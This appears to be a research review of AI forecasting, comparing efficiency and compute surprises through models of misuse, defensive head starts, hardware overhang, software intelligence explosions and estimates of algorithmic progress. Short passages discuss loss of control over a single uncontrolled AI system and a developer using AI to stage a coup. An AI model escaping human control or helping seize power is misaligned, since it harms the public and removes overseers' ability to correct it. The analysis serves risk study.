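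*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures capability. It again compares a leader with a small developer. Compute grows exponentially for both, but faster for the leader. The difference in their capability eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit. If the measure has no upper limit, the difference disappears, under mild conditions, only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

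Suppose the leader's compute is $b^t$ and the small developer's is $a^t$, with $b > a > 1$. The gap between the logarithms, $t \ln b$ and $t \ln a$, grows over time. Taking logarithms again gives $\ln t + \ln \ln b$ and $\ln t + \ln \ln a$, which differ by a constant. The leader therefore keeps a permanent advantage even if performance grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The same ability can look limited or unlimited depending on how it is measured. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability. Its success rate rises by less than one percentage point, but the expected number of tasks it completes before making an error rises from 99 to 999. The improvement matters far more to someone who needs a long chain of correct steps than to someone who needs a single correct answer, who will hardly notice it.

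Many of the dangers people fear from misuse have a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, for example, a better model may not add much danger. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that small developers may eventually reach such thresholds even if only the leaders can reach them today. But they note that other quantities, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly it adapts to active defenders, may have no limit. Where there is no limit, the leader keeps an advantage, which could help it to protect others or to dominate them.

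### The defensive head start

If leaders encounter dangerous capabilities first, they can warn others and help build defences before those capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that a leader could use its model to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. This is a serious objection to the claim that efficiency surprises are more dangerous, because an efficiency gain improves the defender's model as well as the attacker's.

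In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks that trying to keep a fixed capability out of terrorists' hands indefinitely would be ineffective and highly invasive, because training it keeps getting cheaper. She would rather use the buffer to prepare, and many of the measures she sketches don't require AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security.

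If a dangerous capability needs $10^{26}$ FLOP with the old methods, the leader already has it, and the small actor would acquire it in 4.2 years with efficiency growing threefold a year. A shared 100-fold efficiency surprise eliminates this buffer immediately, while a 100-fold compute surprise leaves it intact. Defenders can't easily make up the lost time, since human and institutional responses may not speed up when AI does (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). Toner herself doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years.

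A head start is also useful only if defenders finish in time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that gives selected defenders early access to a new model and plans to release it publicly at time $\tau$. Defenders finish deploying their protection at a random time $T_P$, and sophisticated adversaries obtain a comparable model elsewhere at a random time $T_S$. The defenders get a real head start only if

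$$T_P < \min(T_S, \tau)$$

Commey assumes that each event has a constant chance of happening at any moment, at rate $\mu$ for the defenders and $\lambda$ for the adversaries. The probability that the defenders succeed is then

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

In Commey's baseline, adversaries need about 1.05 years on average. If defenders need one year on average and the developer never releases the model, the defenders have a 51 per cent chance of finishing first. If an efficiency gain then halves the average time that adversaries need, the defenders' chance falls to 34 per cent. Giving more compute to the leader alone would leave the defenders' chance at 51 per cent, unless the adversaries relied on stealing or copying the leader's model.

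The same model also gives a reason for wider access. States and organised criminals can often steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no way to get access. Restrictions can therefore delay defenders more than the most capable attackers, and cheaper training could help correct this imbalance. Commey doesn't conclude that open release is better overall, because it also helps opportunistic attackers who would otherwise have had no access.

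Whether equal improvements favour attackers or defenders can depend on how large the improvements are. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a race to find flaws in software. The software has $N$ flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them independently with efforts $A$ and $D$. One unit of effort finds one flaw, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. As long as neither effort exceeds $N$, the expected number of usable flaws is

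$$S = A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

In this model, a moderate efficiency gain shared by both sides helps the attacker, but a very large one helps the defender. With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If the gain multiplies both efforts by five, the attacker can expect 2.5, because the attacker finds more flaws and the defender still misses half of them. If the gain is tenfold, the defender finds every flaw and the attacker has none to use.

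In this model, concentrated compute is safer only when a defender owns it. If a bigger cluster raises the defender's effort fivefold and the attacker's effort stays the same, the attacker can expect only 0.5 usable flaws. If the attacker has the bigger cluster instead, it can expect 4.5, which is worse than any result when both sides shared the gain.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that once the defender finds a flaw, the attacker can no longer use it. In practice, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) describes both steps as slow and laborious, even where AI has improved attack detection, and especially for organisations with little money or expertise. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the model's optimistic result depends on companies investing in defence. If a company invests nothing, an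 attacker can gain an advantage with even a small investment.

The leader's head start gives people much less protection where attack is inherently easier than defence, as may be the case in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable model for predicting the behaviour of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and AI may increase it. Threats of retaliation may not help either, since suicide terrorists are hard to deter, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes.

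That leaves defences that don't rely on having a better model. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders, so that someone with the knowledge to make a pathogen still can't get the materials. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly for reducing the harm that results from a given level of access, because limiting access becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. If governments already had such defences in place, an efficiency surprise would add less to the risk of misuse.

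Loss of control is a further problem for the defensive argument, because leaders can't rely on a model for protection if they can't control it. A careful leader might see the danger and decide not to use the model, but Pilz and colleagues warn that efficiency gains would still spread the ability to build one like it. According to Fogelson and colleagues, the effect of having many developers depends on what it takes to cause a catastrophe. If a single uncontrolled system is enough, each additional developer adds to the danger. If many well-behaved systems can contain a few bad ones, wider access may make people safer.

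## Models of self-accelerating progress and unused hardware

An efficiency surprise and a compute surprise of equal size would leave the best models equally capable at first, but progress may then differ in speed. Developers can run better software immediately on chips they already own, and AI systems that do AI research may then improve it again, whereas further growth in compute requires new chips, buildings and power supplies. An efficiency surprise could therefore be more dangerous than a compute surprise even if nobody outside the leading developer learned the method. The danger in that case would come from the speed of progress and the concentration of power.

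### Hardware overhang

By 2010, several AI researchers had predicted human-level AI by about 2060. They expected cheap computers to exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and the software to follow about two decades later. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what would happen if the software took much longer. Sandberg summarised their answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

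If software is the last obstacle to human-level AI, computers will keep improving for years after they could have run such a system. This creates a hardware overhang, which is unused capacity that lets whoever finds the right method immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. For example, if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years and the software arrives ten years after the hardware is good enough, a project can run 32 copies for what one would have cost at the start of that period. If the delay is twenty years, it can run about 1,000. If hardware is the last obstacle instead, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so any further acceleration has to wait for more hardware.

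Sandberg concluded that an early breakthrough would be gradual and a late one sharp. He thought a sharp breakthrough would be dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the systems safe, and the advantage of being first would tempt them to cut corners. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses a "fast takeoff" from human-level to superhuman AI within minutes, hours or days.

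Leading AI developers train their best models on about as much compute as they can afford, which is closer to Sandberg's gradual case than to what the overhang argument supposed. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider Bostrom's fast takeoff very unlikely, because compute is scarce and training a new model takes about three months.

Some overhang exists because running a model takes much less compute than training it. Generating a token takes roughly a third as many operations as training on one. A cluster that spent three months training a model on 1.4 trillion tokens could in principle generate about 4 trillion tokens in the next three months. That is about 500,000 tokens a second, enough for 50,000 copies generating ten tokens a second each. Real systems would run fewer copies because chips are less efficient at generating text than at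 training.

A method that cut the compute needed for each answer to a tenth would let the same chips run 500,000 copies instead of 50,000. A cluster ten times as large could also run 500,000 copies, but it would take a long time to build, and outsiders could watch the construction. The better method could be in use within days on every chip whose owner knew about it.

### When better software speeds up research

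A hardware overhang allows one sudden jump, but in a software intelligence explosion, progress would keep accelerating while hardware stayed roughly fixed. AI systems would improve AI software, which would make them more productive researchers. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that such an explosion could be especially rapid because it wouldn't have to wait for factories to make chips.

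Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $R$ the total research effort so far. The standard model assumes that each doubling of $R$ produces $r$ doublings of $A$. Once AI systems do all the research, the amount they do each month is proportional to $A$, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. In symbols,

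$$A \propto R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} \propto A$$

To double $A$, total effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The time it takes, relative to the previous doubling, is

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

Each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last when $r = 2$, and twice as long when $r = 0.5$. The table is based on an assumed first doubling time of 12 months.

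| $r$ | First four doublings, in months | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

In the model with $r = 2$, efficiency becomes infinite after 41 months, but in reality some physical limit would have to stop it first. When $r$ is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates slowly.

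The length of the first doubling matters as much as $r$. If a huge number of AI researchers started work at once and the first doubling took one month, all the times in the table would be a twelfth as long. A 1,000-fold gain with $r = 1.2$ would take about six months. Even with $r = 0.5$, efficiency would grow 16-fold in 15 months before progress became slow. Davidson and colleagues therefore count a large initial speed-up as a possible intelligence explosion even if progress doesn't accelerate further.

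### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate $r$ by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates $r$ at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares this with other published estimates, whose central values run from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models.

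Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It is based on the compute needed to run a model, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so the ratio of their logarithms is just above 1. At that value, if the first doubling takes 12 months, a 1,000-fold gain would take 8.2 years, compared with 10 years without acceleration.

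Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI can already do every research task. In this model, AI systems have to use less compute on the tasks they can do and also learn new ones. Efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks that still need people, while learning new tasks alone spreads a fixed amount of compute over more work. Capability returns, the counterpart of $r$ for learning new tasks, have a central estimate of 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. In simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, $r$ and capability returns both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are weak and the model leaves out compute for experiments.

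None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced a software intelligence explosion, but 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest growth did. Unexpectedly fast efficiency growth is therefore evidence that such an explosion is possible, while unexpected spending on clusters is much weaker evidence.

This evidence, however, depends on measuring research effort accurately. If efficiency had grown twice as fast as Tadepalli estimates, the estimate of $r$ would double from 1.07 to 2.14, but it would stay at 1.07 if research effort had also grown twice as fast. Counting staff may now miss much of the effort, because AI systems do some of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

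Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the feedback loop as it operates today, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities:

1. how much efficiency improves with more research effort;
2. how much more capable AI adds to research effort;
3. how much greater efficiency adds to capability.

Progress would accelerate without more staff or compute if the product of the three quantities exceeded 1. The first is put at 1 and the third at about 6.5, using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The second must therefore be at least 0.15, so a one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

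They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, and they spread that gain over the 16 points by which models had improved since early 2025. They think the engineers probably overestimated the effect, so the true figure may be lower. But it is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, and they say the feedback seems to be strengthening.

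### Will compute hold the feedback back?

AI systems that do AI research need chips for experiments as well as chips to run on. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for instance through better experimental design. They used the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily a firm replaces labour with compute when their relative prices change. A software intelligence explosion is possible with fixed compute if $\sigma$ is above 1, but if $\sigma$ is below 1 it requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

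Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms used far more of it per employee, which suggests that $\sigma$ is about 2.6. But as models grow, testing new ideas may require larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured how many experiments a firm could run near the frontier instead of its raw compute, their estimate was −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking can't replace experiments at all.

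The data are too weak to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every firm spent a third as much compute on research as on training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. If that is correct, the assumed ratio was far too low for at least one of the four firms.

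A bottleneck may also allow a great deal of acceleration before it stops it. Economists often combine research compute $K$ and labour $L$ with the formula

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on compute and $\rho = (\sigma - 1)/\sigma$. If $\rho$ is negative, the labour term disappears as $L$ becomes very large, and $F$ approaches a ceiling of $\gamma^{1/\rho}K$. With $\rho = -0.2$, equal weights and $K$ and $L$ both starting at 1, the ceiling is 32 times the starting value. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly calculates that, with this value of $\rho$, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. At that speed, ten years of progress would take four months.

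Training compute is another bottleneck. Because some methods help large models much more than small ones, part of the measured growth in efficiency came from making training runs bigger. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals $\min(A,T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of methods and $T$ is training compute. With $T$ fixed, better methods increase capability only until $A$ reaches $T$.

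Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that estimates of $r$ contain two errors that work in opposite directions. Many are based on efficiency growing threefold a year, but he now thinks the rate is closer to tenfold, which would roughly double $r$ if research effort were unchanged. They also attribute to researchers gains that came from larger training runs. Ho is inclined to doubt that a software intelligence explosion will happen, but he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports the bottleneck argument with a review of past discoveries, in which the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

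Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses published experiments to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at a fixed, small scale. Using that ratio to correct the estimates above for scale would reduce an $r$ of 1.89 to 1.02, and an $r$ of 1.2 to 0.65.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Davidson agrees that $r$ needs a downward correction but expects it to be small. The correction is large if researchers measure a method's benefit years after discovering it, when training runs are 1,000 times bigger. Davidson thinks AI companies compare models released much closer together, so compute has little time to grow between them.

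He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3. But part of that gain may depend on the larger training run. To exclude that part, the company could train a model using the 2026 methods and only $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the old methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

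Even a correction of that size could matter, because the central estimates of $r$ are close to 1. The growth rate of efficiency is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain, so lowering the yearly gain from 3.3 to 2.5 reduces $r$ by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, and the model would no longer predict an explosion.

Davidson wants AI companies to publish the real figures. The most useful would be the performance of each year's new methods using the previous year's compute, and a scaling curve showing how much compute the old methods would need to match that performance. Together, these would show how fast efficiency improves when compute stays fixed, as it roughly would during a software intelligence explosion.

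A compute surprise may also make a later explosion in software progress more likely. Forethought's notes suggest that larger training runs could reveal methods that don't work at smaller scales. An explosion that began when developers could use $10^{32}$ FLOP might include many improvements that were unavailable at $10^{27}$.

### Fast progress inside one developer

The access argument depends on efficiency gains spreading while progress from compute stays concentrated. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's comparison of three kinds of intelligence explosion suggests the opposite could happen once AI does the research. In the first, AI improves only software; in the second, it also designs better chips; and in the third, it also builds the factories that make them.

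| What AI improves | Slowest step | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a model (months) | about 50% | $10^{12}$ | Owners of existing chips and algorithms |
| Software and chip technology | Making enough new chips (many months) | about 75% | $10^{18}$ | Chip supply chain also has influence |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Building factories (years) | about 90% | $10^{23}$ | Control extends to much of industry |

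Davidson and colleagues describe these numbers as very rough, and the probabilities ignore obstacles such as regulation and war. The differences in control arise because faster chip production depends on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and elsewhere, and eventually on mines, power stations and builders, while a software intelligence explosion needs only the chips and algorithms that a developer already has. They warn that if such an explosion went far enough, one country or even one company could pull far ahead, and that company's leaders could use AI to stage a coup.

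Other developers might still learn each new method, but too late to catch up. Suppose a rival copies everything the leader discovers, with a six-month delay. The leader's algorithms would be 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's if efficiency triples every year, and 64 times as efficient if it doubles every month.

A software intelligence explosion might also be hard to detect. The developer could run it in an existing data centre, with no new construction visible by satellite and no unusual chip orders. Ho and Whitfill (2025) note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that companies might concentrate on automating AI research instead of selling products with broad economic effects, so progress could accelerate before most of the world knew about it. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) describes such an explosion as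 harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories.

In that scenario, an efficiency surprise could be more dangerous because capability would not spread. The extra risk would come mainly from seizure of power and loss of control. Cunningham and colleagues note that sudden increases in capability would leave less time to set up safeguards, and that small differences in technical skill between developers could become large differences in power. The second illustrative forecaster, who thought a seizure of power much more likely after a compute surprise, would have to reconsider if he believed $r$ was well above 1.

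He might not have to reverse his opinion. According to Davidson and colleagues, the developer with the most chips and the best initial algorithms can go through a software intelligence explosion fastest, so a compute surprise that gave the leader a much larger cluster would add to its advantage. Feedback might also be limited to tasks that computers can easily check. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to speed up in areas such as programming and mathematics before it does in messier work, so AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at making weapons or running a government.

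### Room for further growth

The surprises may also differ in how much growth remains afterwards. Suppose a developer can increase its training compute 1,000-fold before it runs out of money or electricity. A tenfold compute surprise uses up some of that growth and leaves a factor of 100, while a tenfold efficiency surprise leaves the full 1,000. If methods don't improve again, the developer can eventually reach 10,000 times its original effective compute after the efficiency surprise, but only 1,000 times after the compute surprise.

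The calculation assumes that the better method adds to the total efficiency gains researchers will eventually make. If they would have discovered it a few years later anyway, finding it early uses up some future efficiency growth, just as a larger cluster uses up some future compute growth. The eventual limit would then be the same in both cases.

Davidson and colleagues nevertheless estimate that software could become about $10^{12}$ times as efficient before reaching physical limits. They assume that the first AI to match top human experts will take $10^{29}$ FLOP to train. A human brain uses about $10^{24}$ FLOP while learning, so matching it would be a 100,000-fold improvement, and they guess that a further factor of $10^7$ may be possible beyond the brain. One estimate of how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency relies on a formula fitted to today's language models. James Tillman,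 a researcher at Forethought, doubts this estimate because the formula implies that an ideal brain could be the size of a honeybee's if it learned for a million years.

Chips are also far from their physical limits, but money, electricity and politics restrict compute much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and note that economic growth may be too slow to support ever larger investments in AI. So over the next few years, a developer that has just made an unexpected gain in efficiency may have more room to grow than one that has already spent heavily on compute.

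The limit on spending can rise, however, because better AI is worth more. In its essay arguing that efficiency gains could lead developers to buy more compute, Epoch AI pointed out that computing hardware accounted for about 0.6 per cent of American GDP and wages for about 60 per cent. If AI could do all human work, businesses would have reason to increase compute spending's share of GDP up to 100-fold. A method that improves the best models also makes larger training runs more profitable.

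Compute investment rose more than 1,000-fold while algorithms became much more efficient, which is consistent with efficiency gains encouraging spending. That doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase, since optimism about AI could have encouraged both research and spending. The effect of efficiency on spending might also be weak. Distillation mostly helps developers behind the frontier, so it gives the leader little reason to train a larger model. Demand may also reach a limit, as it once did for ordinary computers, whose share of American GDP rose to about 1 per cent by 2000 and then fell, although computing continued to get cheaper.

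Compute can also lead to efficiency gains, because larger clusters allow more experiments. Forecasters should therefore account for a possible surprise in compute or efficiency as soon as they learn of a surprise in the other.

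## Estimates of how fast efficiency improves

Forecasters need a rough idea of the usual rate of efficiency improvement to judge whether a gain is surprising. Researchers estimate that rate from existing models' training compute, release dates and test scores. Their central estimates for language models range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, with even wider margins of error.

### Two methods

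One method tracks the least training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. A researcher picks a score on some test, finds the first model that reached it, and looks for later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. If the first model took $10^{25}$ FLOP and the model that used the least two years later took $10^{23}$, the compute needed fell tenfold a year.

The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once, including those that set no record. A simple version is

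$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $C$ is capability, $F$ is training compute, $k$ is how strongly capability rises with compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. This makes use of more data, but the researcher has to assume a particular relationship between compute and capability. Most versions also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date.

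### Early estimates

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained 15 published image-recognition models to measure how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The least compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. They suggested that a slowdown to a twofold reduction every five years would be a clear sign that algorithmic progress had faded.

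Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) pointed out that such results depend on the chosen score. An old design can reach an easy score with a little more compute, which makes newer methods seem to add little, but it might need an astronomical amount to reach a hard one, which makes newer methods seem responsible for all the progress. They found that this choice could change the estimated pace about tenfold. They instead fitted a statistical model to about a hundred image-recognition systems and estimated that compute requirements halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli quotes a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months for their halving time.

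Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the statistical approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of close to threefold a year. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did. Their efficiency estimate became the standard one, although an updated analysis widened its 95 per cent interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

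### Current estimates

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, returned to the least-compute method. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), and drew a line for each of a dozen scores on the index. The slopes ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. An average that gave more weight to the better-supported lines was 57-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

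Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the equation above. They first combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. To find $k$, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained several sizes with the same methods and data, so differences in capability should reflect compute alone. The average $k$ was 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, which gives

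$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The result depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to estimate $k$. Llama 2 alone implies a 4-fold gain a year, while Llama 3.1 alone implies a 20-fold gain. A smaller effect of compute on capability means that better methods account for more of the improvement.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It first estimates how strongly the horizon responds to compute within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, then uses that estimate to infer how fast effective compute must have grown to explain the observed growth in time horizons. Factoring out the growth in training compute leaves an efficiency gain of about 3.5-fold a year.

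In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho estimated that efficiency improves about tenfold a year when all training compute is included, but said his answer might change from one day to the next. As a check, he compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and scored far higher on a broad test of knowledge. The comparison implies a gain of twofold to fivefold a year.

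| Source | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | Least compute, then judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across Llama generations) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Statistical model | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95% interval) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

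These four estimates share much of their data, so their overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and can see its internal results.

### Efficiency against compute

The training compute of frontier models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Tadepalli cites. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, effective compute grows 45-fold, and efficiency accounts for 60 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, its share is a little under half. Across Epoch AI's interval, from 2-fold to 50-fold, the share ranges from about a third to nearly three-quarters. It is therefore unclear whether compute or efficiency has contributed more to recent progress.

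They also make it hard to say how large an efficiency gain would be surprising. A 25-fold gain next year would be about eight times what the 2024 study implied, but well within Epoch AI's interval.

### Why the estimates differ

Developers of the best models rarely disclose their training compute, and the missing data distort estimates of efficiency gains. Scher's data contain no compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, so the line for one of the higher scores starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less. The line treats the difference as a week of progress, although nobody had made such an advance in that week. Ho and colleagues give a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. Treating this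 as a month of progress implies a gain of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

The least-compute method is also sensitive to errors, because underestimating a model's compute will make it look like a record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an estimate of 200-fold a year, largely because of wrong figures for a couple of models.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, suspected that Scher's result depended heavily on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. Shah withdrew that objection. He still considered the method unreliable because choices that shouldn't matter much changed the results a lot, but he agreed that threefold was too low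 for the quantity Scher was measuring.

That quantity is catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Progress at the frontier is how much further the leading developer can get with a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the goal is achievable, may know how the leader reached it, and can use distillation. The usual figure for a distilled model's training compute excludes the compute used to train its teacher model, so the whole reduction in compute looks like an efficiency gain.

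Catch-up is the right measure for the access effect, and Scher sees no reason to exclude distilled models. The frontier rate matters more for the performance effect and for the chance of a software intelligence explosion. If distillation accounts for much of the 20-fold figure, a forecaster who uses that figure for both catch-up and the frontier will overestimate how quickly the best models improve. How much distillation contributed is unclear. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis, and their estimate barely changed when they included them, but developers often don't reveal which models they distilled.

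*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a different weakness of statistical models. Some developers have better methods than others, and this may influence how much compute they use. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose capability rises by one point for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and everyone's methods become ten times as efficient between year 1 and year 2. Developer B always has ten times as much compute as developer A and methods that are about three times as efficient.

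| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| A, year 1 | $10^{24}$ | 0 |
| B, year 1 | $10^{25}$ | 1.5 |
| A, year 2 | $10^{25}$ | 2 |
| B, year 2 | $10^{26}$ | 3.5 |

An analyst who assumes that A and B have equally good methods finds that, within each year, ten times as much compute adds 1.5 points. Between the years, capability at $10^{25}$ FLOP rises by 0.5 points, so the analyst concludes that a year of better methods adds a third as many points as a tenfold increase in compute, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.2. The true factor is 10. If B's methods were instead about a third as efficient as A's, and B used its bigger cluster to compensate, the same calculation would give a factor of 1,000.

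Developers differ enough in efficiency for this to be a serious problem. Even after allowing for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th percentile. Ho's 2024 study made the assumption that Whitfill criticises. Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating and accepts that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of his estimate.

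Benchmark scores may also make newer models look more efficient than they are, because developers may train models to do well on particular tests and questions from older tests leak into later training data. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared models' scores on benchmarks whose results leading developers publish with their scores on other benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 points higher on the published ones, on a scale where the frontier advances by 0.55 points a year, and the difference was not statistically significant. Targeting particular benchmarks therefore probably explains only a small part of the measured gains, though this comparison would miss any improvement that raises scores on all benchmarks but doesn't carry over to real work.

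Post-training is the largest gap in these estimates. The 2024 study measured only pretraining, so it missed the gains developers have since made through reinforcement learning. Later studies use test scores that reflect post-training, but their compute figures mostly leave it out. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most models in his data, with exceptions such as Grok 4. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, leaving it out will increasingly overstate how efficient new models are.

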